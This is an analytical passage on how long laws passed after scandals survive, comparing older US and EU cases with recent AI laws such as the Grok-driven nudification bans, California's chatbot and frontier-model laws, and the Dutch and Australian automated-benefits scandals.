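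The ban also gained little support while it was in force. It defined many of the guns by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and sold very similar rifles. People could keep the guns and large magazines they already owned. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department's research arm, concluded in 2004 that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. Its defenders could point to little that would be lost if it expired, while its opponents were well organised throughout. California's 1989 ban, which was passed after the school shooting and had no end date, outlasted the federal one.

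Unlike the other laws here, Section 215 of the Patriot Act expanded the government's powers. Congress passed the act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records and "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, with an order from a secret court. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005.

Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act nine times, sometimes for only a few weeks. In June 2013 the first document published from the files of Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, showed that the government had used the section to collect records of nearly all the calls made by customers of a large phone company. A government oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress ended this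 bulk collection but extended the rest of the section until December 2019, and later until March 2020. The House and Senate then passed different versions of a further extension, President Trump threatened a veto, and the section lapsed. Investigators could still use it in cases they had already opened.

A sunset clause is a weak guarantee that an emergency power will be temporary. Section 215 lasted more than 18 years, although it was originally due to expire after four. Sixteen parts of the Patriot Act had the same original end date, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Section 215 came under serious threat only after a second shock, this time about surveillance rather than terrorism, and it still lasted almost seven more years.

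### How the Snowden disclosures helped the GDPR

Snowden's documents also affected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the closest of these laws to AI regulation. It covers many of the same companies, applies across many industries and already limits how developers may use personal data to train AI systems.

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and national regulators could fine them up to 2% of their worldwide income. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes how the lobbying against it nearly succeeded. By May 2013 the responsible committee of the European Parliament had received more than 3,000 amendments and had postponed its vote. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge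 of the text, complained that Parliament was only watering down existing law. Several governments, including Germany's, were resisting the proposal in the Council, where the member states vote. On 6 June the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would not accept less protection than the 1995 directive gave.

Newspapers then revealed PRISM, the NSA's programme for getting data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage tripled after the disclosures.

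Rossi explains why that mattered using the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", in which politicians rely on companies' expertise and companies usually get what they want until voters start to care and politicians look for other advice. The disclosures also damaged these particular lobbyists, who had been working alongside the American government and now looked like its partners in surveillance. Reding called PRISM a wake-up call and presented the regulation as Europe's answer. Conservative members of Parliament asked for a clause against American spying.

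In October 2013 the committee approved a stricter text with one vote against. Albrecht had not expected the committee to accept his privacy amendments in only two hours. In March 2014 the full Parliament backed the text with 621 votes.

DigitalEurope, an industry association, complained that Reding was confusing two issues, since the scandal was about government spying. It had a point, because the GDPR does not apply to national security agencies. The disclosures helped a law about companies because it was already written and under debate, while no proposal on spying was as advanced.

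Rossi's evidence is strongest on Parliament. The same members considered the same proposal a few months apart, so a change in membership or a slow shift in European culture can't explain the reversal. The evidence is weaker on the final law, because the member states did not agree to it until 2016 and European data protection officials had helped shape a strict draft long before the disclosures. *The four year battle for the protection of your data*, a history of the campaign by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, credits both the disclosures and Albrecht's team, which was committed to civil rights before the public was paying attention. If someone else had been in charge of the text, the scandal might not have saved the law.

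The final version allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, twice the original proposal. It has applied since May 2018, and regulators have enforced it, though often slowly. Ireland's regulator fined Meta, which owns Facebook, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The case went back to a complaint that Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, made within weeks of the 2013 disclosures.

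### What the EU has changed since

The European Commission made the first broad attempt to loosen the GDPR in November 2025, when it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. The Commission said it wanted to make European technology companies more competitive and save businesses money without weakening people's rights. A companion proposal that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the data protection part has moved much more slowly.

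The proposed change with the widest reach was to the definition of personal data, because the GDPR protects only data that meets it. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that links codes to names, and sends the records to a software company. Under the proposed wording, which National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, even if it might later pass the records to someone who could. A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court had moved in this direction, but the EU's data protection regulators objected in February 2026 that the Commission was going further than the court.

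The other changes were narrower. According to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, companies would have to tell regulators only about data breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do it. They could also train AI systems on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interests", subject to a balancing test and safeguards. The package would move some cookie rules into the GDPR and have browsers pass on people's choices automatically, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*.

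A small change in the wording of access rights could matter in practice. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to give drivers information about how its automated systems made decisions about them. The omnibus could let a company refuse such a request if the driver wanted the data for an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases and concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results. The institute works for trade unions, and its researchers could only imagine how courts would read the new text. But the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment that might have answered the question.

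The member states dropped some of the boldest changes. EDRi welcomed a first compromise in the Council in March but still wanted the whole package rejected (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an article on when coded data counts as personal. The Council's position also drops the browser plan but keeps the longer deadline and higher threshold for reporting breaches.

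Critics on the other side think the Council gave regulators too much discretion. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that the Council was cutting the text of the law while leaving more for interpretation by the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. If that is right, the GDPR has strengthened the regulators who defend it, as policy feedback theory would predict. The compromise came a month after the regulators objected, which fits this explanation, but the governments may have had their own reasons.

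No part of the data protection omnibus had become law by late November 2026. The Council and Parliament cannot start negotiating until Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

A smaller change to the GDPR, part of a separate package for medium-sized companies, was further along. The regulation already spares most firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use personal data. On 24 November Parliament voted to extend the exemption to firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and limited turnover or assets, unless their use of data poses a high risk. The vote was 572 to 44 (Italpress, *Il Parlamento europeo dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"*). The measure still needed the Council's formal approval (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

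The GDPR's main rights and duties were still intact more than eight years after it began to apply. The EU had also strengthened enforcement in late 2025 with a separate regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations.

### A tax reform from ordinary times

The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 did not follow a crash or scandal. Reformers in both parties wanted lower rates and fewer special tax breaks, and they spent about two years negotiating a deal that combined the two. The act cut the top rate on personal income from 50% to 28% and the rate on company profits from 46% to 34%, and paid for the cuts by ending or shrinking many tax breaks.

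Parts of the bargain soon came undone. Congress raised the top personal rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993. It also created new tax breaks, often temporary ones that their beneficiaries then lobbied to renew. The 1985 tax code had 25 expiring breaks, while 141 were due to expire within two years in 2010, according to Mercatus Center's *What Can Be Learned from the Tax Reform Act of 1986?*

In Patashnik's account, the tax reform failed to last because it did not change the politics of taxation. Each tax break benefits a group that notices when it is removed, while the benefit of a simpler code is spread across everyone. The members of Congress who wrote tax law also kept their power to grant favours and their reasons to use it. By contrast, airline deregulation, another ordinary-time reform in Patashnik's book, abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, so the old airlines no longer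 had anyone to lobby for protection.

Some parts of the 1986 act lasted better than the word "unravelled" suggests. Rogers and Toder found in *Trends in Tax Expenditures, 1985-2016* that government revenue lost to tax breaks fell from nearly 9% of national income in 1985 to 6% in 1988. It then rose gradually but was still below its 1985 level in 2016. Mehrotra and Bayer also call the reform's history an unravelling, but add that later Congresses pushed it back substantially without overturning it completely. The company tax rate was the most durable part. It rose by one point in 1993 and then stayed at 35% until 2018. Brannon and Gray (2017) took their title, *The Incredible Durability of the U.S. Corporate Tax Rate*, from this stability, though they describe the wider reform as coming undone by the end of the 1980s.

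The act had many of the advantages people hope for from calm lawmaking, including time, expert preparation and support from both parties, but its top personal tax rate lasted about four years. Dodd-Frank, which Congress passed after a crisis and almost entirely with one party's votes, kept its main threshold for eight years.

### Comparing the cases

| Law | Legal form | End date | Who applies it | Organised supporters | Industry investment in compliance | Result by late 2026 |
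|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug laws, 1938 and 1962 | Statutes | None | FDA approves each new drug | Doctors, patient groups, established drug companies | Very high | Kept, mostly strengthened |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Statute and agency rules | None | Existing bank regulators and a new bureau | Consumer groups; some large banks accept it | High | Mostly kept, parts weakened |
| Drilling rules, 2010–16 | Agency rules | None | A reorganised safety agency | Environmental groups | Moderate | Loosened, then partly tightened |
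| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | Statute | After 10 years | Police and prosecutors | Gun control and police groups | Low | Expired in 2004 |
| Section 215, 2001 | Statute | After 4 years, then extended | FBI and a secret court | Intelligence agencies | Low | Lapsed in 2020 |
| GDPR, 2016 | EU regulation | None | National data protection authorities | Regulators, digital rights groups | High | Main text intact, changes pending |
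| Tax reform, 1986 | Statute | None | Tax authority | Few | Low | Partly reversed |

Like the rights charters, these cases can show how a law survives or fails, but not how often. Two of the seven post-incident laws have ended, counting the drug laws separately. None would have ended if we had replaced those two with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal. Both lists leave out laws that legislators passed after forgotten accidents and quietly repealed. We also have only one tax law to represent ordinary times, which is not enough.

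The only two laws here that ended completely both had an end date, but some laws with end dates survive. Drug companies want faster reviews and the FDA wants the money, so both ask Congress to renew the fee programme. The gun ban had determined opponents and needed new votes in both chambers to continue. The more renewals a law needs, the more likely it is to lapse. If each renewal has an independent 90% chance of passing, a law that needs nine has a 39% chance of surviving them all.

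Whether a reform is a statute or an agency rule matters most when control of the government changes hands. Three administrations revised drilling rules without going through Congress, while opponents of Dodd-Frank needed votes from the other party in the Senate and won only a partial rollback. In a closer comparison with the drilling rules, Congress responded to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill by passing a statute that required double-hulled tankers, with a timetable that ran until 2015. That requirement has survived every change of president since. A statute is weaker protection when the regulator's budget can be cut, as the consumer bureau's history shows.

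Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. It points out that the response to the 2008 crisis worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. The drug and privacy laws fit this pattern. The FDA already existed in 1938, and most European countries had data protection authorities before the GDPR. The regulators that existed before Dodd-Frank have also been less vulnerable than the consumer bureau it created. But the bureau regulates a politically contested subject and has a single director whom the president can dismiss, so its newness may not be why it is more vulnerable.

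Legislators seem more likely to loosen these laws for smaller companies. The 2018 banking law raised the size at which strict standards applied, and the EU's record-keeping exemption does the same for data protection. Congress also exempted smaller companies from parts of Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010 and 2012. Legislators can present such changes as help for small business, but a higher threshold can also exempt firms large enough to do serious harm, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank.

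Industry investment protects a law best when the money is already spent. An owner of a double-hulled tanker would gain nothing from repeal of the double-hull requirement, and might lose business to cheaper ships. Companies pay for GDPR record-keeping every year, so even one with a good system would save money if the duty were repealed. Drug trials are also a recurring cost, and drug companies have often asked the FDA to accept less evidence. They have seldom asked Congress to abolish the approval requirement, which would let competitors sell drugs without any trials.

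## What has happened to AI laws passed after incidents

The oldest post-incident AI law compared here is fourteen months old, whereas American drug approval has lasted for most of a century. No legislature appears to have weakened any of the four main AI laws passed after incidents, though a court has put one on hold. Legislators have replaced or postponed two of five comparable laws from ordinary times, but those two are the oldest of the nine, so age may explain the difference.

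The nine laws counted here are prominent ones mainly about AI or AI-made images, adopted since 2024 in the EU, Britain and four American states. They are not a representative sample, since American states adopted about a hundred AI measures in 2025 alone, and a different selection could change the counts. We count a law as post-incident if legislators adopted it after a widely reported harm that its supporters gave as a reason, even if it had been proposed earlier.

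| Law | Trigger | Adopted | Legal form | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Teenagers' deaths | October 2025 | State law; users can sue | January 2026 | In force |
| UK ban on nudification tools | Planned before the Grok scandal, passed after it | April 2026 | Crime | June 2026 | In force |
| Minnesota ban on nudification | Women's complaints, then Grok | May 2026 | State law; civil penalties | August 2026 | On hold since October |
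| EU ban on nudification tools | Grok | July 2026 | EU regulation; fines | December 2026 | Just in force |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | None | 2024 | EU regulation; fines | Originally August 2026 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | None | May 2024 | State law; civil penalties | Originally February 2026 | Replaced before it applied |
| UK offence of creating sexual deepfakes | None | June 2025 | Crime | February 2026 | In force |
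| California SB 53, on frontier models | None | September 2025 | State law; civil penalties | January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, on frontier models | None | December 2025 | State law; civil penalties | January 2027 | Not yet applied |

### Laws that the Grok scandal helped along

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and built into Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users used it to edit photos of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

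Lawmakers had already begun work on most of the laws that followed. In December 2025, the British government announced its ban on nudification tools, which make a clothed person in a photo appear naked, as Geo News reported in *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*. Erin Maye Quade, the state senator who wrote Minnesota's ban, had started on it two years earlier. A group of women had told her that a man they knew was turning their social media photos into realistic sexual images, according to CBS News' *Request by Elon Musk's xAI to temporarily halt Minnesota nudification technology ban*. Similarly, the 1938 drug law and the General Data Protection Regulation were both stuck in a legislature when a scandal made them easier to pass.

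Only the EU's ban seems to have started with Grok. The European Commission had proposed changes to loosen the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reports that the deal negotiators reached in May added the ban to that package. Lawmakers therefore didn't need a separate bill for the ban, because they could add it to one already under negotiation. That bill also had a firm deadline, since the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun in August.

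### Britain

According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, critics had accused the government of delaying the 2025 offence of creating sexual deepfakes. When the Grok scandal led ministers to bring it into force on 6 February 2026, prosecutors also got more time to bring cases. They can now do so up to three years after the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*.

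The ban on tools for generating fake intimate images, part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, became law in April and took effect on 29 June. Anyone who makes or supplies such a program or service can go to prison for up to three years, and directors who knowingly allow it commit the crime along with their company. The ban covers a tool if a reasonable person would think it was for that use. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people making images without consent.

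That wording fits an app sold for undressing people in images. It is harder to apply to Grok, which people use for many other things, so the offence may not cover the kind of product that caused the scandal. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a general image generator with weak safeguards was supplied for undressing people.

The rules for chatbots have a different gap. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services where users share material with each other, so Ofcom, the media regulator, could investigate X because Grok's images appeared there, but not the images people made in the separate Grok app. The government promised in February to close the gap. The act passed in April was a step toward bringing chatbots under the rules on illegal content, and it requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint, according to MLex's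 *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In October, Ofcom was still discussing with SpaceXAI how the Online Safety Act applies to the standalone app.

Enforcement has been slow so far. Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January and by October had finished gathering evidence but had not reached a provisional finding. X could respond to any provisional finding before Ofcom makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police on the tool ban, came out three and a half months after the ban took effect. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several police investigations into Grok images stalled because officers could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people abroad. The article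 is a contributor's summary of earlier reporting, so it is weak evidence of how common these problems are.

The companies have changed more than this enforcement record suggests. Ofcom reports that the standalone Grok app now blocks images of real people in revealing clothes, and that X hides content labelled as pornography from users who have not proved their age. Ofcom obtained some of these changes by pressing for them, including changes to the standalone app that it had no power to order. Such agreements can work quickly, but they depend on the regulator's continued attention, which Downs and Coffee expect to fade.

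### The EU's ban

The EU's ban is broader than Britain's. A company may not sell or offer an AI system that can make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has adequate safeguards. This covers general-purpose image generators, whose developers have to show that their safeguards are good enough. The ban also applies to anyone who uses an AI system to make such images. The Journal reported that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

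The first disputes over the ban will probably be about what "adequate" means, since users find ways around most safeguards and no filter stops every attempt. If regulators accept almost any filter, the ban could stay popular and in force but change little. Companies had five months to prepare, compared with two years for the original high-risk duties, which suggests that legislators expected compliance to be cheap.

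### Minnesota's ban and the two court decisions

One court refused to block Minnesota's ban and another blocked it in a different month, so reports of both rulings are correct.

The law bans websites and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Victims can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Legislators approved it 197 to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's free speech protections because it also covers images that are consensual, nonsexual or never shared.

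Two days later xAI asked for an emergency order before the law took effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in an *Order* of 31 July 2026, because the company had waited nearly three months and so did not seem to face immediate harm. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction for similar reasons and found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Frank also declined to pause the law during an appeal (Miller 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

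The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then granted that pause on 2 October, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The law had been enforceable for two months.

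Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant an injunction, so the order may mean the appeals judges saw merit in the free speech argument. It is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The scope of the pause is a little unclear. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the district court only to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI. If the appeals court granted no more than that, other companies still have to comply.

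Eight months earlier, the same appeals court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a 2023 law against deepfakes meant to influence elections. The challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months. The outcomes may differ because xAI acted sooner, so they are weak evidence of whether judges treat laws passed after a scandal differently.

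The Minnesota case shows that overwhelming support in a legislature does not protect a law from a constitutional challenge. This risk may not show up in studies of repeal and amendment, because a challenge can leave a law's text unchanged, as it has in Minnesota. The risk may be higher when legislators write a law broadly while the public is angry. But the Minnesota bill's sponsor had worked on it for two years, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

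A law can affect a company before any court enforces it. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. According to The Independent, xAI had said in January that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing in places where that was illegal. A company that sets its safeguards by location can quickly add them to comply with a law and can remove them just as quickly, and the October order took away one legal reason for keeping them in Minnesota.

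### Bills that did not become law

Some proposals failed or stalled despite the scandal. In January 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or knowingly shared them. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives. The Senate had passed nearly the same bill in July 2024, six months after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but that version did not pass the House. A bill in New Mexico, where the legislature meets for only 30 days in even-numbered years, failed early in 2026.

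The comparison includes only laws that passed, so it leaves out these bills. The Senate acted on the same idea after two separate scandals, but neither attempt produced a law. Even when an incident creates wide agreement in one chamber, the other may not schedule the bill.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243. While legislators were considering the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

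SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise mistake it for a person. At least every three hours, a chatbot must remind users the company knows are children to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

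The strictest proposal did not become law, even after the deaths. Some children's groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after late amendments that they thought had weakened it. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that it might amount to banning children from using companion chatbots at all.

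SB 243's private right to sue could help it last in practice. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on a state agency's budget or a prosecutor's interest. Lawyers who bring such cases may also gain a reason to defend the law. But the law may require little of companies. In November 2025, before it took effect, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which goes beyond what the law requires. For a company like that, even full compliance would change little, which Brinks and colleagues call insignificance.

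### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

No single event prompted the EU AI Act. The Commission proposed it after several years of expert work and consultation. Its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a later regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review calls it the EU's first substantive amendment to the Act.

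The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to meet their duties weren't ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Politicians also wanted to ease the burden on companies. Arba Kokalari, one of the members in charge of the text, told the European Parliament that it was pausing the AI Act and cutting bureaucracy. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект*.

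Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and criticises the amendment for leaving them largely in place. But the amendment also makes some permanent changes. Machinery that contains AI now has to meet only the safety rules for machinery. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a high-risk safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. More medium-sized companies qualify for lighter rules. These changes narrow the law, but its duties for hiring, schooling and credit have only been postponed.

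The same regulation tightened the law in places. It banned nudification tools, and legislators halved a proposed six-month grace period for marking AI-made content, which ended on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays*. The ban requires much less of companies than the postponed duties do. An image generator's developer needs filters for one kind of misuse, while a company selling hiring software needs risk management, documentation, tested data and human oversight.

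### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado's AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but publicly expressed reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026. On 27 April a federal judge barred the state from punishing any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The legislature replaced the law in May.

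xAI thus attacked a law from each group within four months, and both states lost the ability to enforce their law against it, at least for a time. The states then reacted differently. Colorado's governor and many legislators already wanted to change theirs, so the lawsuit added pressure to a revision that was under way. Minnesota has defended its ban in two courts. Hardly anyone in Minnesota's legislature had opposed the ban, and a politician who proposed weakening it would have to explain why to victims.

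In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. He then asked experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

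Several of the companies covered by SB 53 were already publishing documents like those it requires, and Anthropic supported the bill. The law may therefore last because these companies had to change little to comply. The duties to report incidents and protect employees are a better test of whether the law changes what companies do, since a company would have most reason to avoid them when something had gone wrong.

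New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law, which does not apply until January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If we measure durability from adoption, the concessions to opponents don't count as weakening, because Hochul made them a condition of signing. When opponents win most of what they want before a bill becomes law, the law is less likely to face repeal.

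California's two laws are the closest comparison. The same legislature passed both in the same month, the governor signed them two weeks apart, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. One followed teenagers' deaths, while the other had no single trigger. Neither appears to have been weakened so far. If one outlasts the other, the laws' age, state politics and courts cannot explain the difference, though their different subjects might.

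### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law could block many of these state laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this enforcement ban from the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter ban but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected.

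In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. Under the order, the draft should not override state laws on child safety. That exception could protect SB 243 but not SB 53, though Congress could leave it out of the final law.

The exception for child protection laws is the best evidence in this record that passing a law after an incident might help it survive. Politicians who want to remove state AI rules have been unwilling to remove the ones that protect children, partly because of well-publicised deaths. But child protection was popular long before chatbots, and the same exception would have covered a child safety law passed in a year without a serious incident.

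### The US government's actions in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of the most capable AI models because of their capabilities, not because they had caused a disaster, so these actions do not show how long post-incident reforms last. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

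The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outside groups therefore cannot easily tell whether officials are applying the framework and would have trouble noticing if officials stopped.

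A later president could cancel the framework with another order, and the Commerce Department can change how it uses export controls without asking Congress. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order in this way on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The US AI Safety Institute, which dates from the same period, survived. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a different emphasis, and went on testing models. An office with staff and working relationships with companies may be harder to abolish than the order that led to it.

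### How much so short a record can show

The record is too short to show that any of these laws will last, but it does show some early failures. Colorado's law failed before it applied, and Minnesota's lost its force against xAI after two months.

None of the four post-incident laws has been weakened or postponed, but they are so new that this is only weak evidence that they last longer. We counted the time from each of the nine laws' adoption until legislators first weakened or postponed it, or until early December 2026 if they had done neither. The five ordinary-time laws total about 6.9 years, with two such setbacks, in Colorado in August 2025 and in the EU in July 2026, or about 0.29 a year. The four post-incident laws total only about 2.7 years. At the same rate, we would expect 0.29 × 2.7 = 0.8 setbacks among them so far, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−0.8, or about 45%.

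The answer also depends on what counts as a setback. If we ignore postponements and the EU's smaller changes, the only failure is Colorado's replacement of its law in 2026, and the chance of seeing no failures among the post-incident laws rises to about 70%. If we also count court orders, at least one post-incident law has had a setback. On the first set of assumptions, legislators would have to leave all four laws alone until late 2028 before the chance of seeing no setbacks fell to 5%. Even then, the laws might have lasted because of their subjects, since three of the four ban something that almost nobody defends.

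The calculation assumes the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for laws with delayed start dates. Legislators changed both the EU's and Colorado's rules shortly before companies had to obey them. An approaching deadline makes the cost of a law concrete and gives its opponents a reason to act together. Most post-incident laws took effect within a few months of adoption, so their opponents had less time to organise. A short delay could help a law survive its first years, though it also gives companies and regulators less time to prepare.

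### Two older scandals about automated decisions

Two scandals from before the current AI boom can be followed over a longer period. The Dutch and Australian governments used automated systems to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to. Both scandals led to official inquiries and promises of reform.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check. The model gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. Officials then demanded that parents repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or missing papers. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had done unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election that followed and stayed in office.

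Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used a flawed averaging calculation rather than machine learning. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their income in tax records would be A$26,000 for the year. Robodebt divided that by 26 fortnights and counted A$1,000 as income in each one, including those on benefits. The government then treated the person as having hidden that income and demanded money back unless they could prove otherwise with old payslips. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people before it stopped this averaging in 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, made 57 recommendations in July 2023.

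| Promise or recommendation | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands: compensate parents | More than 40,000 recognised as victims, but many claims unfinished |
| Netherlands: a public register of government algorithms | Online since December 2022, but no general legal duty to use it |
| Netherlands: a supervisor for algorithms | A unit in the data protection authority since January 2023 |
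| Netherlands: compulsory human rights assessments | Official guidance, but no general duty in force |
| Netherlands: replace the childcare benefit | Planned for 2025, then 2027, then 2029 |
| Australia: repay unlawful debts | Settled in 2021, with a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 |
| Australia: restore an expert council on administrative law | Restored in October 2024 |
| Australia: a general law on automated decisions | Consultation held, but no law passed |
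| Australia: a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Still under consideration |

Both governments did best at paying money and setting up or restoring small bodies, and worst at imposing general legal duties that would restrict what every agency does. Victims can sue for compensation, and journalists can count the unpaid claims. A duty to assess algorithms in advance mostly protects people who don't yet know they will need it, and the government that has to propose this duty includes the agencies that would have to carry it out.

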